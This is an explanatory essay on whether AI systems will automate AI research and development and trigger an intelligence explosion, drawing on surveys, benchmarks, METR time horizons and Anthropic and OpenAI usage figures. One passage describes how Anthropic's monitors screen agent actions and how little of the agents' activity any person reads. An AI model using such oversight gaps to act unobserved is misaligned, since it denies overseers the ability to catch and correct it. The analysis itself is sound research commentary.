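# Will AI systems build superintelligence, and will the people who build AI be automated first?

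## What is being claimed?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them and use their existing models to help make the next ones. This work is called AI research and development, or AI R&D: the ideas, code, data, experiments, training runs and evaluations that go into a better model, and the decisions made along the way.

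AI companies want AI to do much more of their research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems build their own successors.

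Many people in the field expect automating AI research to lead to superintelligence, meaning an AI system or group of systems that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. Their argument depends on five claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. AI systems take over the work of AI developers early, before they take over most other work. This is false if translators and accountants go first, or if AI companies keep finding new things that only people can do.
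2. Handing that work to AI makes AI research faster. It might not, if research is really waiting for something else, such as computing power for experiments.
3. The speed-up compounds. Better AI speeds up research, which brings better AI sooner, which speeds up research again. This fails if each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that the gains shrink.
4. The process carries AI past human experts in every field. A system could be superb at training models and still lack what it would need to run a factory or develop a drug.
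5. All this happens soon, in years rather than decades.

If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five are true is only about 33% (0.8⁵). But the argument describes only one route to superintelligence, so a false claim wouldn't rule out the others. Even if AI never learns to do AI research by itself, people might still reach superintelligence by doing the research themselves, with more chips and more years.

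Experts disagree about where the argument is weak. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants kept misunderstanding one another because they pictured the process differently, and the report describes four of these pictures. In the explosive one, AI does a growing share of the research and raises research productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a thousandfold. In the "fizzle", automation spreads just as widely, but the discoveries add too little to drive another round. In the third, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still devise the research programmes and so set the pace. In the fourth, research becomes very fast but keeps needing new kinds of contribution from people, so AI progress accelerates and the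 developers keep their jobs.

Early evidence may not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, which one observer sees as a sign of limited intelligence and another blames on poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. Some academics outside the companies doubt the whole framing. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, called it a "hype train". In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa allowed that AI progress might speed up but did not see that as a game changer. He mainly doubts that the gains would compound, and someone can share that doubt while accepting everything the companies report about their own use of AI.

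### From an idea to a finished model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would make fewer mistakes in long calculations if it saw more worked solutions in training. Picking that idea over a dozen others takes research judgment. So does designing a test, which involves deciding how small a model to use, what to compare it with, and what result would count as success. The test has to be small because computing power is scarce. Companies divide it among trying out ideas (experiment compute), training the finished model (training compute), and serving customers.

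Most of the next stage is software engineering. Somebody writes the code for the experiment, collects or generates the worked solutions, removes the bad ones, starts the run and keeps it from crashing. AI models already do a good deal of this. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand simulated tasks for training future models. When the results come back, somebody must judge whether the improvement is real and whether it would hold up in a far larger model.

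Changes that pass go into the large training run, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers spread the computation over the machines and tune the kernels, the low-level code that maps operations such as matrix multiplication onto a chip. In the newsletter *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) counts kernel work as core to AI development because it determines how much training a company gets out of its hardware. Someone also has to monitor the run, which Chan and colleagues describe as tricky work that involves many rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. The last step is evaluation. Running the tests is engineering, while deciding what to test and how to interpret the scores is research. Researchers get new ideas from the results, and the cycle starts over.

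Toner and colleagues sort these tasks by the two main jobs at a frontier company. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The line between the jobs is blurry, and authors draw it in different places. Chan and colleagues count writing and debugging code as part of designing an experiment, whereas Toner and colleagues assign coding to engineers and experiment design to scientists. A claim that AI has automated some percentage of "engineering" or "experiment design" therefore depends on which tasks the author includes in the term.

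How much the division matters depends on where progress comes from. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Clark, a co-founder of the company, write that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between, they say, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Clark's newsletter makes the same case in much the same words, so the two texts represent a single opinion from within Anthropic. If this opinion is right, most of the cycle is the kind of work AI already does well. But Favaro and Clark concede that Claude, Anthropic's model, is still far worse than people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

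### Frontier developers and other programmers

The people who build frontier models are a tiny fraction of all software developers. They probably number in the thousands. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 staff in mid-2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, and that count would include salespeople and lawyers. There are tens of millions of software developers, and most of them write things like booking systems, games and payroll software.

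People who build AI and other programmers use the same kinds of coding tool, so the two groups are easy to confuse. A 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that 47% of developers used AI tools every day. But automating a payroll programmer's job does not directly bring the next AI model closer. An AI company could also hand its entire research process to AI while payroll programmers kept their jobs for years, because their employers change slowly or their work depends on knowledge nobody has written down. Employment figures for programmers are therefore, at best, indirect evidence about whether AI can build AI.

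### Computing power, better methods and effective compute

AI models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that need less of it to reach the same capability. The second is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the simplest case. If new methods each year reach a fixed level of performance with half the computing power needed the year before, effective compute doubles every year even when training compute stays the same.

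Suppose a company used 100 units of computing power to train last year's model. Better methods now reach the same performance with 50 units, so each unit is worth two of last year's. The company has also bought more chips and trains its new model with 400 units. Its effective compute is 400 × 2 = 800 of last year's units, an eightfold rise, with a factor of four from chips and a factor of two from methods.

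Measured rates are similar. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a median estimate that better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute for notable models and an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold annual algorithmic progress. Multiplied together, these mean effective compute grows about 11.6-fold a year.

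If the supply of chips stopped growing, only the factor of 2.83 from better methods would remain. To restore the old growth of 11.6 times a year, AI researchers would have to improve methods about 2.4 times as fast as before. The idea of a software intelligence explosion depends on whether AI could improve methods that fast on a fixed stock of chips, and then faster still.

The calculation assumes that the two factors are independent, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* breaks the measured gains down into individual innovations and finds that much of the apparent progress in methods may result from growing computing power. Some innovations improve large models far more than small ones, so the measured gain rises as models grow, even without new discoveries. If progress in methods does depend on computing power in this way, a freeze on chips would slow both factors,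 and automated researchers would face a harder task than a factor of 2.4 suggests.

### Good's machine and Cotra's correction

The idea of self-improving machines is decades older than the companies now pursuing it. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind.

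Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. The page *I. J. Good* on the website SuperintelligenceRecord lists this forecast among failed predictions. The error in the date does not affect the rest of his argument.

In Good's version, no job is automated before the others. The machine surpasses people at everything before it starts designing machines. The current argument requires only a system that is good at AI R&D, even if it is bad at other things.

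Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI would start speeding up AI research long before any system surpassed people at everything. Popular accounts after Good, Cotra wrote, suggest that people do all the research at a steady pace until a superintelligence takes over and makes years of progress in days or weeks. Cotra expected a more gradual change. Researchers were already giving small jobs to GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and one of them put off coding tasks for six hours when ChatGPT went down. If such help makes the next model a little easier to build, researchers can delegate more to that model, which makes the following one easier again. Cotra concluded that anyone whose forecasts assumed people would do all the research should expect the milestones earlier. Cotra left open how much of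 the acceleration would come before full automation and how much after it.

Take-off usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow according to how long it lasts. If most of the acceleration happens before AI reaches human level, which is an open question, a fast take-off could follow a long and visible build-up.

Recursive self-improvement is less clearly defined. In the strict sense, it means that AI systems design and train better successors, which then do the same. The Associated Press article *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that works towards that goal with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that models have helped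 to create their successors in a supporting role for years. The looser definition therefore makes the claim true but unremarkable, and only the strict one leads to Good's explosion.

### Automating a task, a job and a research process

"AI can do the work of an AI researcher" may refer to a single task, a job or the whole research process. Evidence that AI can do a task does not show that it can do the whole process. A task is a bounded piece of work. Favaro and Clark describe how an employee's tasks get larger with experience, from repairing an export button, to finding out why a network slows down under load, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. A job combines many tasks with responsibility for the outcome. The research process includes all the jobs and the handovers between them.

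Automation is mostly measured task by task. The most detailed example is Anthropic's index of its own automation, described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 internal R&D tasks and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of the task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

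A company could reach AL4 on every task in such an index and still need people to set the goals and accept the results for each one. Jobs might disappear anyway, if one supervisor could cover the work of ten researchers. The list of tasks also changes. Chan and colleagues expect people to move towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, which was hardly part of the work before AI took over the experiments.

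Toner and colleagues divide the work of building AI into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Full automation would have to include the top two levels, but in January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for either. Most evidence therefore concerns the lower levels, and clear signs of progress at the top may appear only shortly before full automation.

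The claim that AI developers will be automated first covers all four rungs of the job. It also reverses an older intuition. The forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* begins with its author's former view that AI development would obviously be the last job to be automated, because an AI that could do it could go on to automate every other remaining job.

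## Why would the people who build AI be automated before everyone else?

The older view, that AI development must be the last job automated, assumes that an AI able to do it would take over all other jobs at once. But if AI took over AI development in 2030 and needed another five years to master everything else, AI developers would be automated first, and everyone else would follow by 2035. The older view implies a limit on how long other jobs can outlast AI development, but it gives no reason to think they would disappear before it. AI development would come last only if it were also harder to automate than almost any other work, which AI researchers themselves long seem to have believed.

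### Where AI researchers ranked their own job

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Later surveys used much the same wording. In one version of the next questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022), the research group behind the surveys, asked how many years it would take for the chance that an occupation was fully automatable to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It told respondents to consider when automation would be feasible, not when it would be adopted.

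The table gives the median number of years from 2016, according to where respondents had studied as undergraduates.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations | 131 | 169 | 104 |

All three groups expected AI researchers to be automated last of the four occupations, more than 30 years after surgeons. The dates themselves are not very reliable, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to master all occupations five years before mastering AI research, even though AI research is one of those occupations.

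In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, who again placed "AI researcher" after the other three occupations. They gave an even chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2116. Some also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was "computer and mathematical" (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56).

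But opinion was already changing. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that forecasts for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the forecast for AI researchers was earlier. This forecast moved about 22 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone among respondents who answered in the format quoted above.

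The 2023 respondents also gave much earlier dates when asked about tasks. They expected AI to be able to replicate a good machine-learning paper within 12 years and to research and write one within 19. They gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, which is 69 years before their date for every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggest that it may come from the framing of the questions or from some respondents thinking of adoption despite the instruction not to. So although the surveys are good evidence that researchers ranked their own job late, they don't reliably indicate when AI could do it.

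### The argument turned round

*AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI developers would be automated before other workers. Current AI methods need a lot of data, which could take a long time to collect for many occupations. AI companies might also need help from people in those occupations, who may fear for their jobs and stall. The writer argues that AI developers, by contrast, accept the risk to their own jobs and automate whatever they can. They know AI development best, so they put the most effort into automating it. Others who expect AI developers to be automated first add that computers can check much of the developers' work, and that the work doesn't require robots or permission from outsiders.

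Knowing the work does make it easier to automate. A company that wants to automate insurance claims has to learn how claims handlers think, while a developer whose coding assistant fails can investigate the same afternoon. But much of what AI developers know is programming, which millions of other programmers also know, so this advantage applies to software work in general. The rest, especially research judgment, is hard to write down even for people who have it. The surveys also fit this argument poorly, since the people who knew AI research best expected it to be among the last jobs automated. They may have seen difficulties that outsiders miss, or they may have overrated the difficulty of their own work.

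The post contains no data on willingness, but the claim is plausible. Many AI developers own shares in their employers and would profit from success, while insurance claims handlers generally would not. Resistance in other occupations mainly affects adoption. A translators' association might keep machine translation out of the courts, but it could not stop anyone from building a good machine translator.

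AI developers also leave a digital record of almost everything they do, including code, every change to it, experiment logs and written discussions. Electricians leave very little, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated that it would be 17 years before a machine could wire a new house. But translators and accountants leave digital records too, and AI developers have the fewest records of their largest decisions. A company changes its code constantly but does few very large training runs, so it has few examples of good or bad choices about what to put into one.

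The parts of the job differ more in how easily a machine can check the work. A computer can run a new kernel to test whether it gives the right answer faster, so a company can train a model by trial and error on thousands of such problems without anyone grading the attempts. Clark concedes in *Automating AI Research* that this makes kernel design unusually well suited to AI. Research results are harder to check, because somebody has to pay for a large run to learn whether an improvement holds at full size. Clark describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction to explore, and the agents found techniques that beat the company's own baseline on an AI safety problem. The experiment was small, and the techniques had not carried over to a production model when Clark wrote.

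The remaining reasons are that AI research can be automated without robots or outside permission. Many desk jobs don't need robots either, but few can be automated with so little involvement from outsiders. A firm that sells automated accounting has to win over thousands of clients, each with its own software and habits, and the law may still require an accountant's signature. An AI company can hand a research task to its own model tomorrow. This reason most clearly separates frontier developers from payroll programmers, whose employers have to be persuaded one at a time.

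### What the companies want

AI companies have a strong motive to automate their own researchers, because the best ones are scarce and expensive. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, mentions reports that Meta offered $100 million signing bonuses to researchers at rival companies. It also quotes Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research, who thinks the people driving the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". If an AI system could match them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies, limited by its computing power.

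AI companies openly aim to automate AI research. OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and said that month that it had done so. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called automating scientific discovery one of the company's main priorities. Google DeepMind is more guarded. Clark quotes it as saying only that automation of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, "should be done when feasible". The startup Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million from investors to automate AI research.

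The companies also try their tools on their own work. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that when OpenAI announced its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the model had helped build itself. In the same article, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls recursive self-improvement "a present phenomenon", though only "in the broadest sense".

It is harder to show that the companies rank automated research above their other goals. The best evidence is Anthropic's prospectus, if Mowshowitz is right that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan. But Anthropic dates that step "20XX?" and calls full recursive self-improvement "not inevitable". Spending doesn't settle the question either, because the same coding agent that Anthropic or OpenAI sells to a bank can also write training code.

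### Clark's case, skill by skill

In May 2026, Clark tried to show from public evidence that AI was mastering the skills of AI development one after another. Some of the test results Clark collected appear below.

| Skill | Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software | SWE-Bench | 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code | CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
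| Building machine-learning systems for competitions | MLE-Bench | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | Anthropic's internal test | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the training program in the last row run four times faster. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it would take 12 years before AI could replicate a machine-learning paper. About two years later, models had nearly solved CORE-Bench (second row), which is an easier test because the AI receives the paper's code.

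The weakest result was in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. On PostTrainBench, AI agents tried to fine-tune small open models to score higher on various tests. By April 2026 the best agents' models scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by the models' original developers. Clark considers this "already quite meaningful", given how skilled those developers are.

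Models were also working alone for longer. Clark cites METR's estimates of models' time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. It grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Many of an AI researcher's chores, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person only a few hours. Clark argues that AI systems can combine such chores into larger projects because one AI agent can now direct several others.

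Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety", but is unsure how much of AI research it can take over. Clark gives a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. The 2027 figure is lower because Clark thinks research needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. Clark's examples of creative work were modest and came mostly from mathematics. In one, a Gemini model tried about 700 open problems and produced 13 solutions, of which the mathematicians involved found one interesting. AI systems have since solved far harder problems, which weakens this reason for doubt, although a proof is much easier to check than a research programme.

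Clark's case doesn't establish the order of automation. The scores in the table show AI developers' tasks being automated quickly, but they can't show this happening to developers first, because every row measures AI on the work of building AI rather than on other work such as bookkeeping or translation. SWE-Bench draws on ordinary software projects, so it doesn't even separate AI developers from other programmers.

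### Broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, made the opposing case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argued against the common view, held by several heads of AI companies, that AI will change the world mainly by speeding up science.

Erdil and Barnett argue that research jobs involve more than reasoning about abstract problems, which AI does well. Researchers also pursue goals over months, cope with surprises, coordinate with colleagues and, in many sciences, handle equipment. An AI that could do all of this would have the abilities that most other jobs require, and many of those jobs require less. A system that can run a six-month research project can presumably also manage a marketing campaign or handle insurance claims. So they expect that by the time AI can do all of research, it will already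 have automated much of the rest of the economy.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that automating ordinary work is worth far more than automating research, even before accounting for the difficulty of automating research completely. The United States spends between 3% and 4% of its national income on research and development, while wages for all kinds of work make up more than half. AI companies need revenue to buy chips, and most of the possible revenue is in ordinary work. On this view, AI would transform the economy mainly through its use in millions of workplaces, and a breakthrough inside one company's data centre would play a much smaller part. Erdil and Barnett later acted on this conclusion by co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

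The argument about abilities is stronger for research in general than for AI research, because AI researchers work at a computer and don't need the manual skills a biologist does. What they do need is judgment, persistence and teamwork over long projects. These are general abilities, so the argument still has force, but companies can also train models for them narrowly. A model might learn from thousands of past machine-learning experiments how to manage a long series of them, and still be a poor marketing manager.

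Even if the same model could do both AI research and insurance claims work, the AI company's own researchers would also get it first, because insurers would need contracts, trials and legal advice before their claims departments could use it. Erdil and Barnett's ordering therefore depends on companies deploying AI widely while it still lacks some abilities.

The argument about money shows where the largest market is, but an AI company may want something else more. The combined pay of a few thousand frontier developers is trivial compared with everyone else's. A company that automates them hopes to build a better model than its rivals have, which it could then sell to that larger market. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how much automation would speed up the research. If the speed-up were only slight, Erdil and Barnett would be right about where the value lies.

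### The last few tasks

Nearly every job includes some tasks that are much harder to automate than the rest, and people keep the job until AI can do those too. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets done at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That limit is ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work and a hundred times when it does 99%, and people are still employed in both cases.

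Jobs that combine many different tasks are harder to automate completely. If a job has 40 kinds of task and AI has a 98% chance of being able to do each one by some date, the probability that it can do all 40 is only about 45% (0.98⁴⁰), assuming the chances are independent. For a job with five kinds of task, it is about 90%. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the true gap would be smaller, but narrow jobs such as transcription or routine telephone support would still be more likely to be fully automated by that date. AI development is a broad job, ranging from fixing bugs to deciding what a company should build.

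Truck driving shows how long the last tasks in a job can take to automate. In 2016, researchers expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers within 10 to 13 years. By 2023, after years of work on self-driving vehicles, the forecasts had moved to later dates.

On the other hand, automating AI research doesn't require copying the human job. Researchers interview applicants, train junior colleagues and argue over budgets, and an AI system could skip much of that. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues on the blog Cold Takes that AI would have to fully automate only a relatively limited range of work. Karnofsky concedes that tasks only people can do might still hold up an explosive acceleration of science, and that the blog's case against this is not thorough. If the range is that limited, fewer tasks could hold up the automation of AI development than its job descriptions suggest, although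 choosing what to research next would still be one of them.

### Exposed early, or first to go?

A job is exposed to AI to the extent that AI can do its tasks, and it is fully automated only when no task is left for a person. The most exposed job may therefore not be the first to be fully automated. For example, AI might do 80% of AI developers' work in 2028 but not all of it until 2036, while its share of telephone support work rises from 40% in 2028 to 100% by 2032. Telephone support staff would then lose their jobs first, even though developers had been more exposed for years.

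Most of the reasons for expecting AI developers to be automated first support only the weaker claim that AI will affect their work early. Familiarity, digital records and machine checking make large parts of the work easier for AI to learn, but they do nearly as much for programming in general. Clark's test scores also support an early effect, but they support full automation only if AI also acquires the research judgment that the tests don't measure.

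Willingness, freedom from outside permission and the companies' motive give more support to the stronger claim. The final tasks in any job are expensive to automate, but AI companies have an unusual reason to pay for it and can hand those tasks over as soon as a model is ready. Still, effort and access can't make a hard task easy. The older view and Erdil and Barnett's argument are both about full automation, so AI developers could still be the most exposed workers even if either is right. Erdil and Barnett give the better reason to doubt that AI developers will be fully automated first, because their argument explains why the last part of research would require such general abilities.

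The order in which jobs are automated matters less for superintelligence than for the workers. If AI took over telephone support and bookkeeping some years before AI research, it could still improve itself later. But by then AI companies would have revenue from automating much of the economy to spend on chips, and governments and the public would have had years of warning.

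## How much of the work of building AI do AI systems do now?

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at Anthropic and finishing nearly half of the shorter tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. People still chose what to work on and decided which results to trust. The best evidence comes from the companies' own records, because public tests like the ones Clark collected measure single skills under controlled conditions. But the companies choose which figures to publish, they sell the models, and in several cases a closely related model graded the work.

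### Writing the code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have given a higher figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

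The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines gives two hundred lines of routine tests more weight than a two-line fix that took a day to find. If Claude wrote 80% of the eightfold output, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, and people were surely not writing more by hand than before. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes auto-generated code and some of Claude's work that its tracking missed. So 80% probably understates Claude's share of the code, and the figures suggest that engineers now type very little. Whether more code makes research faster is a separate question.

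Staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, though many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged, and Anthropic estimates from past changes that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This estimate is firmer evidence than staff impressions because it is based on real incidents, but a reviewer can also catch more bugs by raising more false alarms.

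Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code finishes a job without correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would have taken a person two to three days.

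A Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and a fault found a week later would probably not affect the score. Engineers also learn which jobs Claude handles well. If they stop giving it jobs it can't do, the success rate rises even when the model stays the same.

### Leading a task

Code is only part of the work, and Anthropic's automation index is meant to cover the rest. IT之家 reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, with a person only supervising, up from under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work in August.

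Some of that jump may come from where the threshold lies. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks in February, with an engineer stepping in two or three times on each, a modest improvement that removed those interventions would move all of those tasks past the threshold within a few months. The index could jump again in the same way, because nearly two-thirds of the work was still at the collaborative level in August, though full autonomy is a much harder threshold to reach.

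Anthropic built its list of tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, all from July 2026. A decision that two people reach over lunch leaves no such record, so the list may leave out some of the work that AI does least. Claude models did the grading, and they could misread the records in Claude's favour, for example if an engineer never wrote down the half hour spent repairing an agent's plan. Any percentage of this kind also depends on how the tasks are weighted, because they range from tidying a log file to choosing the data for the next big model.

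"Supervised" can mean that each action gets very little attention. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. An automatic monitor that checks each action before it runs blocked about 0.002% of them. Another monitor reviews past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Both monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not poor research. Engineers also see the results of the work they asked for, but nobody can read most of what the agents do.

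### The research intern at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks that a person chooses and directs, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The definition sets no success rate, so a system that completed one such task in five might qualify.

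The amount of work researchers give to agents has grown extremely fast. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November the median was $2,400, according to a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. The median rose fourfold in about three months, doubling about every six weeks. That is slower than the rate Emberson estimated for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

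All of these figures measure effort. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding a serious bug. The decline in requests for human help at OpenAI is better evidence that the agents are useful. Several teams there held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked those questions instead. This evidence doesn't rely on an AI grader, and the researchers had no reason to make the agents look good.

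OpenAI also estimates the share of delegated tasks that the agents finished without human help. The table shows these estimates as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents managed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The low score is striking because coding is supposed to be what AI does best. The failures may be due to the fact that this code has to be both correct and very fast on large numbers of chips. The score also shows how AI can write most of a company's code and still fail at much of the programming when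 left alone, because code counts as AI-written even if an engineer had to correct the agent twice before merging it.

In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months had needed this kind of help at least once. The task lengths are estimates, an AI classifier decided which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

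The trend from March to October could also be misleading, because researchers changed what they delegated. In January, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were doing noticeably more monitoring of runs and giving more technical help. If agents are much better at monitoring than at other work, doing more of it raises their overall success rate even if they don't improve at any task. For example, if they succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 17% of everything else, and monitoring made up a tenth of all tasks, the overall rate would be 23%. Monitoring would have to grow to nearly half of all tasks to raise that rate to 46% without any improvement. A shift that large seems unlikely, so some of the rise is probably real improvement.

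The success rate may even understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI says that researchers gave them more complex work as the year went on. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because some three-hour tasks are much harder than others. Giving old and new models the same tasks would measure the improvement more cleanly.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR does roughly that. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which METR calculates as follows.

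1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. The original set combined two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new shorter tasks.
2. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks against the clock. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
3. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the length of the task and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls.
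4. The time horizon is *h*, the length at which the chance of success is 50%.
5. METR repeats this for many models and plots their horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the time the horizon takes to double.

For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a *b* of 1.2 would succeed at about 90% of ten-minute tasks and 10% of six-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may well finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes, but it will fail about half the time. Few employers would accept that failure rate from a person, but METR can't accurately measure horizons at much higher reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

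The next table combines estimates from METR with some that Anthropic and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, have quoted.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | 1 to 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
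| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

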